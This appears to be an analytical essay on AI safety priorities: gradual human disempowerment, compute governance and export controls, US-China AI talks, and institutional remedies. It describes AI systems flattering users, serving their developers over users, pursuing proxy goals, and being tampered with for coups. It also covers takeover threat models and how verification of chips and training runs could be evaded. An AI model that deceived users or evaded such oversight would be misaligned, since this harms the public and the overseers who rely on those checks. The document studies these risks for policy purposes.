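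Davidson worked out a scenario in which the help never arrives. In it, users prefer AI that flatters them and their political side. Companies stop offering systems that tell the truth about where AI is leading, because those systems make the companies look bad, and eventually even their own staff have no truthful AI to consult. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still not very likely. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and he thinks that might carry over to questions they can't check. Employees would also have good reasons to want honest systems for themselves.

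Davidson and Kulveit's side disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Davidson means an AI that is honest with its users and acts in their long-term interest. Kulveit's side means something weaker, roughly an AI that does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Most technical alignment work would have to achieve Davidson's stronger kind of alignment before postponement became safe.

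### Does it help to see the problem coming?

When Forethought launched, a member of its team doubted the value of working on gradual disempowerment. He expected people to foresee the bad outcomes and prevent them, especially with help from advanced AI. Where they didn't, he thought history would be particularly hard to steer. A critic replied that foresight isn't enough, because these outcomes result from social dilemmas, in which each actor does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off.

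In an example with assumed numbers, ten rival firms each decide whether to let AI run the company without human approval. A firm that does so gains 5 units, but every firm, including that one, loses 1 unit because people lose some control over the economy. Each firm therefore gains 4 by going ahead, whatever the others do. If all ten go ahead, each gains 5 and loses 10, a net loss of 5. Even if the managers foresee this, none of them has a reason to hold back alone.

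An AI adviser that serves one firm faithfully would recommend going ahead. In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the researchers behind the gradual disempowerment paper similarly argues that even if each person had a fully aligned AI representative, the representatives might not be able to solve important collective problems in people's favour.

Davidson thinks coordination will be easier than that, because only a few states and companies lead in AI, they deal with each other repeatedly, and cooperation can be stable when cheating brings retaliation. In the example, ten firms could agree to keep human approval and punish any firm that dropped it, provided they could see what the others were doing. Davidson's own attempt to make the opposing case describes how such monitoring could fail between countries. One country's AI can't verify another's without inspecting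 its code and training data, and the other country refuses because the inspecting AI might pass on what it learns.

The historical evidence is inconclusive. Kulveit's side used the British monarchy to show that formal power can become empty, since officials still collect taxes in the king's name but he has almost no say in how they do it. A reader objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to others. If AI followed that pattern, people would notice the struggle, as Davidson expects. They might still lose it, since the kings also noticed and most of them lost.

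### What would decide between the two sides

The main premises and the evidence that would bear on them are these:

| Question | The case for waiting needs | The case for starting now needs | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people notice in time? | Clear warning signs while people still have influence | Loss of influence before the harm is obvious | How often boards and officials overrule AI advice, measured over several years |
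| Is the later AI on people's side? | Honest advice on politics and power, available widely | AI that mainly serves the organisations that control it | Tests of whether models are as frank about their developers as about anyone else |
| Can rivals cooperate? | Few actors who can check on each other | Many actors, or no way to check | Whether companies keep agreements that cost them customers |
| Can people undo the damage? | Institutions that can take back what they hand over | Changes that lock themselves in | Cases in which a government or firm automated a function and later returned it to people |

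Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that losses of human influence in the economy, politics and culture could reinforce each other until they were effectively irreversible. Even a slow process can have a point of no return, and people may pass it before they agree that anything is wrong.

One unfavourable answer to the four questions is enough to defeat the case for waiting, but the case for starting now also requires that work done today be of some use, and that is its weakest part. Kulveit and his co-authors acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. The critic in the Forethought discussion thought a neglected problem might need a lot of work before it became tractable. That is possible, but the same argument applies to any neglected problem, so it supports a small exploratory effort more than a large programme.

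80,000 Hours takes a similar position. It lists several objections, including that advanced AI will solve the problem by default and that there may be no good solutions. It still thinks some people should probably focus on the problem, mostly by researching how serious it is and what could be done.

Slow and fast scenarios may be too closely linked to deal with one after the other. Kulveit grants that gradual disempowerment matters most if no rapid loss of control happens first, but he thinks it also makes coups more likely, because a state that no longer depends on its citizens is easier to seize. If he is right, putting off all work on the slow scenario also means giving up some protection against a fast one.

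Much of the evidence in the table would arrive late. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord makes this point about the date of transformative AI, for which his 80% range is 3 to 100 years. He expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is very close, when only the bluntest responses will still be possible. His median is 2038, and he also thinks there may well be time for work that takes years to produce results, such as a doctorate or a new research field.

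### The argument from personal skill

The best division of effort across the field doesn't determine what each researcher should work on. One technical researcher found the arguments for gradual disempowerment important and couldn't refute them, but decided to stay in technical alignment, where he had many ideas and his work was going well. He had no ideas about disempowerment, and he admitted that this tempted him to dismiss the problem so that he could carry on with a clear conscience. He thought that other people, in both technical and governance work, should consider taking it up.

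In the example with 1,000 people, the first unit of extra work on slow structural failure was worth 3.2 times as much as one on takeover. If an alignment researcher can do 10 units of work a year on takeover but only 2 on slow structural failure, staying is worth 10 and switching is worth 6.4, so she should stay. She should switch only if she would be at least 31% as productive in the new area, perhaps after some retraining. A political scientist who can do 1 unit on takeover and 6 on slow structural failure should work on slow structural failure.

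The argument is sound for her, but it doesn't show that the field has the right number of alignment researchers. A thousand researchers could each be right to stay in alignment while the field's effort remains badly divided, because they acquired their skills when the field had different priorities. Students who haven't specialised yet can change this most easily, as can the programmes and funders that decide what to train them for. The argument doesn't apply to a large funder, which can hire a political scientist as easily as an alignment researcher.

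Individuals also have to guess what others will do. If all 100 newcomers in the example saw that slow structural failure was the most valuable choice and went there, that area would have 150 people, and the next person would do more good working on misuse or war. Ord suspects a similar problem with AI timelines. Hedging against early AI is sensible, but he worries that the people working on the transition may collectively be betting on early AI rather than just hedging against it, though he finds it hard to know their full portfolio.

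Good advice for a whole community can therefore differ from good advice for most of its members. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* argues that the effective altruism movement, which includes many AI safety researchers and donors, would do more good if it spread its people and money over more areas. The areas it suggests include AI-enabled coups, the preservation of democracy and gradual disempowerment. The movement could follow that advice without asking any productive alignment researcher to leave alignment, if enough new recruits and money went to other areas.

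## What compute governance and international coordination cover

Compute governance and international coordination both deal with who may build the most capable AI systems and how large those systems may be. They should therefore help most in scenarios that begin with such a system, and less where the harm comes from ordinary systems that firms and public offices already use.

### Why chips are a point of control

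Besides chips, developers need data and algorithms to train a model, and both are easy to copy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave four reasons why chips are easier to control:

- Governments can detect them. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity.
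- Sellers can exclude people from them, by refusing to ship a chip or rent it out.
- Inspectors can count them and work out how much computing they can do.
- Very few firms make them. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC had about 90% of contract manufacturing of the most advanced chips in 2020, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes.

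A model is much harder to control once it has been trained, because a copy can run on far fewer chips than training required, and thieves can steal the model or its developer can publish it. Sastry and colleagues therefore argued that governments have to regulate the development of AI as well as its use to prevent the worst harms. For the same reason, compute governance works poorly on small deployments of existing models.

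### The instruments in late 2026

Export controls are the most developed instrument. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended them to cover renting chips as well as shipping them. Chinese companies had been using American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. One of their suppliers was Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026).

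Under the new rule, described in the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. TechCrunch estimates this threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts serving such customers. Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, though American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt.

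The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a wider system of export limits that the government had never enforced. The controls on China aren't a complete ban either. The United States allows some sales under licence, including Nvidia's H200, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

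Export controls restrict who gets chips, but they don't limit what American companies train. A longer American lead could give those companies time to be careful, or they could use it to get further ahead. The controls also make agreement with China harder, at least in the short run. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rule, which came out three days before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

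Cloud providers' customer checks are supposed to stop people from evading the controls by renting chips. Most developers rent, so knowing who owns a data centre doesn't show who is using it. Under the November rule, exporters should keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before going ahead. These checks don't show what the customer is training.

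Reporting thresholds require developers to tell a government when they train a model above a certain size. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report very large training runs and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. Those rules began to apply in August 2025.

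The American and European thresholds are hard to compare because the American one measures computing capacity and the European one measures a finished training run. If each H100 can do 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed (both are assumed round figures), 750 chips would need about 13 months to reach the European threshold.

Location verification would show whether a chip is still where its owner says it is. Sastry and colleagues proposed an international registry of AI chips, but a registry soon goes out of date if nobody can check the entries. In one method of checking, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer that only it could have signed. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose answer arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. In May 2025 American legislators introduced the Chip Security Act,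 which would require location checks on exported AI chips. Governments otherwise rely mostly on declarations. Malaysia's trade minister, for example, said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

Workload verification would show what the chips are doing, ideally without revealing trade secrets. A developer could save snapshots of a model during training and let an inspector rerun a short stretch of training between two of them. If the rerun doesn't produce the second snapshot, the developer has misreported the training run. The inspector would also have to make sure no other chips are doing undeclared work, which is probably harder. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that some compute policies were already in pilots while others still needed fundamental research.

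There is no international cap on training. One way to impose a cap is to limit how fast chips can exchange data, so that nobody can link enough of them for a very large training run. Another is to require several parties to approve such a run before the chips can carry it out.

### What an international agreement needs

An agreement needs a shared limit, a way to verify it and a response to breaches.

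The limit has to be on something both sides can measure. The number of operations used in training is the obvious choice, but the two sides would have to decide which operations count. Developers now improve models a great deal after the initial training, and can use one model to produce training data for another. If the limit covers only initial training, developers will move work to the later stages.

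Verification probably has to work in two stages. Cheap monitoring, such as satellite images, power-use records and chip registries, can run all the time. When it raises an alarm, inspectors visit the site or go through the logs. False alarms could be a serious burden. If monitors checked 1,000 data centres every month and wrongly flagged 1% of them (both assumed figures), governments would face 120 false alarms a year, some of them at military sites where foreign inspectors are unwelcome.

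The response to a suspected violation has to be quick as well as credible. If a prohibited training run takes three months and a dispute over inspection takes six, the violator has its model before anyone can act. The parties therefore have to agree in advance on how they will respond.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, name two partial precedents. The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out substances that damage the ozone layer, required countries to report their production, and restricted trade with countries that didn't join. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for years after joining. Barnett and Scher think AI is a harder case than most because it will bring large economic and military benefits before development has to stop, and because the data centres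 that a dangerous project needs also have many harmless uses.

### Diplomacy between the United States and China

In September 2026 American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

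The channel could reduce the risk of accidental war. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely reason to use it would be an autonomous agent breaking into computer systems in either country. If that country mistook this for a deliberate attack, it might retaliate. But Triolo said both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

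The plans for the next round were modest. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), which has links to the state broadcaster, expected the two sides to discuss how to classify risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to involve more countries, but did not list a limit on training. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The next round was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

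Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA points out that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. Without a text, the two governments haven't said which decisions it covers or how either could check the other. Trump also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which makes a binding cap unlikely while he is president.

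This diplomacy doesn't count as effort by the AI safety field, because government officials conduct it as part of their trade talks. A count of relevant work outside the field could include it, mainly under war and takeover. But officials can set up a channel much faster than researchers can find out what officials should discuss through it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price."

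### Roughly 400 open questions

Barnett and Scher's paper, a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, gives some idea of how much of this groundwork remains. It contains about 400 research questions and describes four possible futures. In the one they favour, countries first build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and later use it to halt such development, perhaps for decades.

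In the second future, the US government races to build advanced AI in a national project and then uses its advantage to control AI development worldwide. In the third, governments continue to leave companies largely alone. In the last, rival states keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher rated how much of each risk remains in each future.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in, such as a lasting dictatorship |
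|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as today | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Many of the questions are basic. Barnett and Scher ask how many AI chips governments could not quickly find, which computing power they would have to monitor during a halt, and what the US president could legally do to stop AI development tomorrow. The questions they marked as most important, together with their sub-questions, make up about 40% of the projects. One of these questions is how to check that known data centres aren't secretly breaking a halt.

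The number 400 is only a rough measure of neglect. Barnett and Scher wrote the list and decided how finely to divide it, and they say they didn't review all the existing work on each question. Many questions still need a step or two before they become research projects, and some are technical or suitable only for governments. Barnett and Scher expect their own team to make progress on only a small share. McAleese counted about 500 non-technical people in the whole field, many of them campaigners and regulators, so most of these questions probably have nobody working on them full time.

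If so, compute governance and coordination can be understaffed even though they mainly address scenarios that already get a lot of attention. The choice of risks is also narrow, since none of the four columns covers people losing their economic role. Barnett and Scher mention slower disruption of society as an advantage of a halt, but they don't rate the four futures on it.

### A training cap, scenario by scenario

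Suppose all the major states agree to cap the training of any model at 10^26 operations, an assumed figure, and everyone obeys. The table applies this cap to the scenarios in the 2020 survey.

| Scenario | Effect of the cap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | Lowers the risk | A system that can quickly dominate the world probably takes more computing power to train |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Lowers the risk, but less | Future systems are less capable, but many influence-seeking systems may already be in use |
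| "What failure looks like", part 1 | Mostly leaves it | Firms and agencies can keep adopting systems below the cap that pursue the wrong measures |
| War | Probably lowers it | Neither side has to fear that the other will suddenly gain a decisive advantage |
| Misuse | Lowers some of it | The cap stops more capable general models, but not published ones or small specialised ones |
| Other scenarios | Unknown | Nobody has described most of them |

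The verdict on war is the least certain of the five, because it depends on the cap holding. A state that suspects cheating might attack a data centre, and its rival might retaliate. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in the scenario where states enforce limits by threatening sabotage, and low where they cooperate. A cap that nobody trusts could therefore be worse than no cap. A cap also does nothing to prevent wars fought with AI weapons that armies already have.

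How much a cap on computing power limits misuse depends on the weapon. A terrorist who needs a very capable general assistant would have to use a weaker one. But Sastry and colleagues list specialised models that need little computing power as a limit of compute governance, and a model trained only on biological data might be dangerous at a size far below any cap.

The cap could also postpone a risk instead of removing it. Firms would keep accumulating chips to run their existing models. If the agreement then collapsed, they could immediately train much larger models, and capabilities might jump faster than they would have without a cap. Barnett and Scher's plan can prevent takeover only if researchers use the delay to learn how to build safe systems.

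### How better algorithms erode the cap

A fixed cap on computing power weakens over time because researchers find ways to do more with the same amount. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year, the same computing power does 3^t times as much after t years, or 27 times as much after three years.

Suppose a dangerous system would take 10^27 operations, ten times the cap, to train with the algorithms available when the cap begins. After two years, a legal training run can do as much as 9 × 10^26 operations did at the start. Shortly afterwards, a developer can legally train the dangerous system.

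To keep the same margin, the parties would have to divide the cap by 3 every year. The next table shows how this affects verification. Its last column gives the number of H100 chips that could reach the cap in 90 days at the speed assumed earlier.

| Years since the start | What a fixed 10^26 cap allows, in operations at the start | Cap that keeps the original margin | Chips that reach the lowered cap in 90 days |
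|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 |

Inspectors who at first had to find clusters of 32,000 chips would have to find clusters of 1,200 three years later. The smaller clusters are easier to hide, and many more universities and ordinary companies own them. Better hardware makes the problem worse, because each new chip replaces several old ones. Countries could also learn to make their own advanced chips, which would end the control that comes from having few suppliers.

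The cap might slow algorithmic progress, since researchers often need large experiments to find out whether an idea works. If progress slowed to 1.5 times a year, an assumed rate, it would take nearly six years instead of just over two before a legal training run could reach the dangerous level. Developers could also keep their algorithms secret, but they could still use them themselves. Barnett and Scher consider how to protect algorithmic secrets one of the most important research topics, along with what governments could control besides chips.

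Compute governance is therefore mainly a way to gain time. How much time it gains depends on a rate of progress that nobody controls. If dangerous systems are ten years away, a compute cap introduced today could be useless by the time it is needed, unless the parties keep lowering it.

### Does control over chips concentrate power?

Sastry and colleagues include concentration of power among the risks of compute governance. A government that can refuse chips to a reckless company can also refuse them to a critic. Under a licensing system, officials decide which few firms may build the strongest systems. In a national project, the state controls the most capable AI as well as the army and police. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of harmful lock-in from such a project as high.

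A cap that applies to everyone differs from a licence or a national project because nobody may exceed it. Barnett and Scher similarly respond to the worry about authoritarianism by saying they want many countries to control the off switch together, under a treaty with the same obligations for all. They see no safe way to build superintelligence without some coordinated control, so they think the realistic alternative is control by the one country that wins the race.

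Sastry and colleagues propose that, to guard against abuse, governments leave small-scale computing alone, use compute controls only for risks that justify intervention in advance, and follow proper procedures. If several independent parties had to approve a large training run, no single official could authorise one for himself.

These replies address the risk of one country dominating others better than the risk of rulers dominating their own people. Two governments could keep a treaty with equal obligations and still agree to exempt their armed forces. The understanding between Trump and Xi has a similar weakness, since a human who orders AI weapons to suppress protests is also involved in the decision. Even Barnett and Scher rate the risk of harmful lock-in under a halt as "mid", the same as under light regulation. They list how to secure the off switch against illegitimate power grabs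 as an open question.

### Displacement by ordinary systems

The November 2026 export rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to stop rivals from training powerful models, but recommender systems are a familiar example of the problem in part 1 of "What failure looks like". They can maximize clicks and viewing time, which are easy to measure, at the expense of what users value.

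A training cap has the same limitation. A company can replace its accountants with AI by renting a few chips to run a model that someone has already trained. Even if a million companies do this, each uses little computing power and does nothing that an inspector would look for. Governments could use data on computing power to see which companies run the most AI, but they would still have to decide what to do about workers and voters who had lost their bargaining power.

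A cap might slow displacement by delaying systems that can do every job, but it wouldn't undo the displacement that existing systems can cause. The extra time would help only if economists and political scientists used it to work out what should replace people's bargaining power, a question that compute researchers don't study.

More work on compute and coordination would therefore close little of the effort gap. In the narrow version of the assignment table, the gap for the whole field is 0.41. If 100 more people joined and divided their time equally between takeover and misuse or war, the gap would fall to 0.39. If they worked on slow structural failure instead, it would fall to 0.35. The equal split is an assumption that fits the verdicts on the cap.

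## What institutional design and the economics of disempowerment cover

If firms and states no longer need people's work, they need some other reason to look after people. Researchers in institutional design and the economics of disempowerment try to find one. If these two fields had made enough progress, slow structural failure would no longer be neglected.

### Why societies serve people, and how that could end

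In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures on the whole give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways. They use explicit controls, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The systems also need human labour and thought, so they have to keep people alive, educated and fairly willing to cooperate.
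3. If AI takes over the labour and the thinking, both kinds of control get weaker.
4. Where a system already rewards something that harms people, AI may pursue that reward more effectively than people did.
5. Failures spread, because power in one system can buy power in another.
6. If all the systems drift in the same direction, people end up unable to command resources or influence what happens, and perhaps unable to survive.

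Each firm or ministry adopts AI because it works better or costs less, so none of these steps requires an AI system to want power or to disobey anyone.

People can buy what they want mainly because someone pays them to work. American consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI did most of the work, most of the money would stop going to workers, and they would have less say as consumers over what the economy produces.

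States depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is a large part of why states built schools and extended political rights.

Culture depends on people too, because ideas have had to spread between human minds. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, but one that AI systems create and pass on wouldn't need healthy human followers. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. This shows that AI can carry a cultural pattern. But people also spread Sydney because they found it entertaining, so it is weak evidence that such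 patterns will push human interests aside.

Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In the relative case, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems can't be relied on to keep each other in check, because influence between them can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to shape both laws and public attitudes. The state could tax AI companies and support people who lose their jobs, but that would move the problem elsewhere, because people who live on state payments have less influence over the state, which gains power over them.

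Kulveit complains in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) that people expect the state to fix the economy, then culture and democratic institutions to fix the state, and then the economy or the state to fix culture. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all three systems are coming to need people less at the same time.

The chance that all three systems fail depends heavily on how closely their failures are linked. If each has an assumed 30% chance of failing, all three fail in only 2.7% of cases when the failures are independent, but in 30% when a single cause makes them fail together. The paper gives good reasons to expect a link, but it doesn't estimate how strong it is.

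### Who pays for the state

A simple calculation shows how a state could stop depending on its workers. In this example, national income is 100, and the state taxes labour income at 30% and capital income at 20%.

| | Labour gets 60% of income | Labour gets 10% of income |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from labour | 18 | 3 |
| Tax from capital | 8 | 18 |
| Total revenue | 26 | 21 |
| Labour's share of revenue | 69% | 14% |

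The government could make up the lost revenue by raising the capital tax to about 26%, but labour would then provide only 12% of the total, so the state would depend even less on workers. If the economy also doubled in size, revenue at the original tax rates would be 42. The state would be richer than before, even though tax from workers would have fallen from 18 to 6.

Labour's share of GDP could fall even further. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, modelled a world in which computing power can do all economically valuable work, and found that the share falls towards zero. This can happen without wages falling, because in his model wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, while the economy grows with the supply of computing power. If total wages stayed at 60 while the economy grew from 100 to an assumed 6,000, labour's share would fall from 60% to 1%.

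A falling labour share is therefore a sign that the state's budget depends less on workers, and it can happen without anyone becoming poorer. Rising wages may also be falsely reassuring. In a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, inspired by earlier economic simulations, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

The tax calculation leaves out who owns the capital. If every citizen owned an equal share, all the revenue would still come from citizens. But they would have less leverage than workers do, because shareholders can't strike, and selling their shares just passes the asset to someone else. Sales taxes don't restore the state's dependence on citizens either, because when people who live on public payments pay sales tax, the state is getting back some of its own money.

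### The comparison with oil states

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. Its rulers therefore have less reason to give citizens a say in government, and they can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as evidence of what happens when a government doesn't need its people's work.

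Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar comparison in a series of essays called *The Intelligence Curse*. The name refers to the resource curse, the tendency of some countries with valuable resources to end up with worse governments and poorer citizens than one would expect. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier version of one essay, makes the main claim that labour-replacing AI makes factories, data centres and other non-human inputs more important than people. Society then has less incentive to care about people, and those who already hold power become harder to remove. According to a note added later, the main concern is whether people as a whole keep their influence and can still change society, rather than inequality between people.

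The comparison is imperfect, and some of the differences make AI look worse than oil. An oil state still needs people as soldiers, police and officials, but AI could do those jobs too. An oil state also sells to foreign customers who pay with what they earn from their jobs.

Other differences make the comparison less alarming. Some of the economic damage from oil comes from volatile prices and from an exchange rate that makes other exports too expensive, and AI income needn't have those effects. Many rich countries would also already have strong courts and free elections when advanced AI arrives. Norway was a stable democracy with a working tax system before it found oil, and it has remained one. But most Norwegians still work and pay income tax, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a state stops needing its people's work.

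The state also usually owns the oil, whereas private companies own most leading AI systems. A government that depended on taxes from a few AI companies would have to keep those companies happy, so it might lose power along with its citizens. Political scientists still disagree about how far oil itself causes authoritarian rule. The mechanism is plausible given what has happened in oil states, but we can't tell from them how likely it is.

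### The remedies in *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy.

| Aim | Examples | How far the proposal goes |
|---|---|---|
| Measure human influence | AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the share of popular culture that people create | Names indicators but sets no danger levels |
| Limit AI's influence | Human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI owning assets, progressive taxes on AI revenue | Gives the type of rule but no detailed design |
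| Strengthen people's influence | Faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that argue for people's interests, laws that people can still understand | Mostly states goals |
| Align whole societies | Research on how to keep human values in a civilisation of people and AI systems | Calls for new fundamental research |

They expect the limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. Countries that accept such rules may also fall behind those that don't, so the strongest economies could be the ones whose people have the least power.

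Kulveit and colleagues aren't sure that strengthening democracy by letting citizens vote directly on more questions would serve them better, because it would make the state more vulnerable to harmful cultural changes.

### Four institutions in more detail

Some proposals in institutional design are more specific. They deal with coups, secret use of AI, ownership and AI agents.

The first would replace the check that soldiers provide when they refuse to fire. Developers could train military AI to reject unlawful orders, auditors could test it for hidden loyalties, and the state could divide control so that nobody commands every system. Suppose a plot needs 20 unit commanders, each with an independent 80% chance of joining. All 20 would join about 1% of the time. If one AI system ran all 20 units instead, and there were a 5% chance that the plotters had tampered with it, the plot would be about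 four times as likely to succeed.

With three separately built systems, each with the same 5% chance of tampering, plotters who needed all three would succeed about 0.01% of the time. The chance rises towards 5% if one contractor writes the control software for all three. The 1% estimate for human commanders is probably too low, because real officers don't decide independently.

The technical half of this proposal is fairly concrete, because auditors can borrow methods from alignment research. The legal half is much less settled, because both sides in a coup may claim to be the lawful government, and someone has to decide in advance whose orders the machines should follow. Governments may not want such systems anyway. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states are attracted to AI partly because it doesn't challenge authority out of personal conviction.

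The second proposal is transparency about who uses which capabilities. An AI company or government agency would have to tell a regulator or parliament what its best models can do, who may use them, under what restrictions and at what scale. Otherwise a chief executive could secretly put thousands of copies of an unrestricted model to work on his own plans.

The purpose is clear, but the terms are hard to define. If a manager approves 500 AI recommendations a day and spends ten seconds on each, a register could record 500 human decisions even though the manager spent less than an hour and a half on them. Armed forces and companies will also want to keep much of this information secret. The idea is still closer to a principle than a design, because no one has settled what to report, how often or to whom.

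The third is to give the public a stake in AI income, for instance through a fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays everyone a dividend. In the example where labour gets 10% of income, if a fund owned a fifth of all capital, it would receive 18% of national income, as much as the capital tax would raise. As a shareholder, the fund could also vote on how the companies behave.

Whether a fund protects people's influence depends on who controls it. Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and in 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half. A dividend that a government can cut at will gives people income but little power. Personal shares that nobody can sell or confiscate would give them more power, though owners would still depend on the courts to enforce their rights.

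Public finance is the best developed of the four subjects. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a book of sixteen studies, includes a primer on it by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. The studies come from a September 2025 conference at Stanford held by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. In their introduction, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek explain that NBER guidelines rule out policy recommendations, so the book offers policy frameworks without saying what governments should do. Knowing how to raise money from an AI economy also doesn't settle how citizens keep control of the government that collects it.

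The fourth proposal is a set of rules and liabilities for AI agents that buy, sell and sign contracts. In their chapter of the same book, Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh consider an economy full of such agents. The agents could coordinate much better than people, and might get around rules written with human psychology in mind. Agrawal and colleagues summarise the chapter as a case for redesigning contract law, market oversight and other economic institutions.

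The details of liability rules matter because a rule that handles liability well could make disempowerment worse. Suppose an agent signs a contract that costs someone a million dollars. The law could make the agent's user pay, which encourages careful use, or its developer, which encourages careful design. The law could also let the agent hold its own money to cover damages. That would make it easier to compensate victims, but it would also let AI systems own assets, which Kulveit and colleagues want to restrict.

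### Would the power go to AI or to a few people?

Many critics accept that most people could lose influence but expect other people to gain it. One critic of the paper thinks three conditions will probably hold: developers will be able to keep their AI from lying outrageously if they want to, no powerful society will give AI strong property rights before having good reason to trust it, and no war will be so extreme that the combatants risk destroying humanity. Under those conditions, the owners of AI companies would know what their systems were doing and could change course. People would still hold power, though it might become very concentrated.

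One of the paper's authors largely agreed about the three conditions but could still picture serious disempowerment without any of them breaking down completely. This author expected the limit on AI rights to weaken first. The critic wanted a concrete story explaining why shareholders would lose their wealth, and why voters who could see things going wrong would not elect someone who promised to stop it.

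Another author described a possible scenario in which a government adopts an AI slightly more capable than any human. Officials argue over its principles and give it muddled instructions, which rival factions keep rewriting. The AI ends up promoting the growth of one part of the power structure, while everyone else permanently loses influence. This is plausible, but the people in that part of the government might still be in charge, which would support the critic's argument.

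If the critic is right, some of the 15% that the assignment table assumes for slow structural failure belongs under power concentration, which is often a form of misuse. Transparency, public ownership and safeguards against coups would still be useful, but research on how AI changes culture would probably matter less. Another critic thought the paper's own remedies would mostly not help against human power grabs.

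That critic also argued that if alignment worked, people could keep their influence without coordinating. People own almost everything today, and if each owner had a capable AI that faithfully represented them, it could invest as well as any rival and protect the owner's share. Some people would ignore their AI's advice, but others would listen to it and keep their influence.

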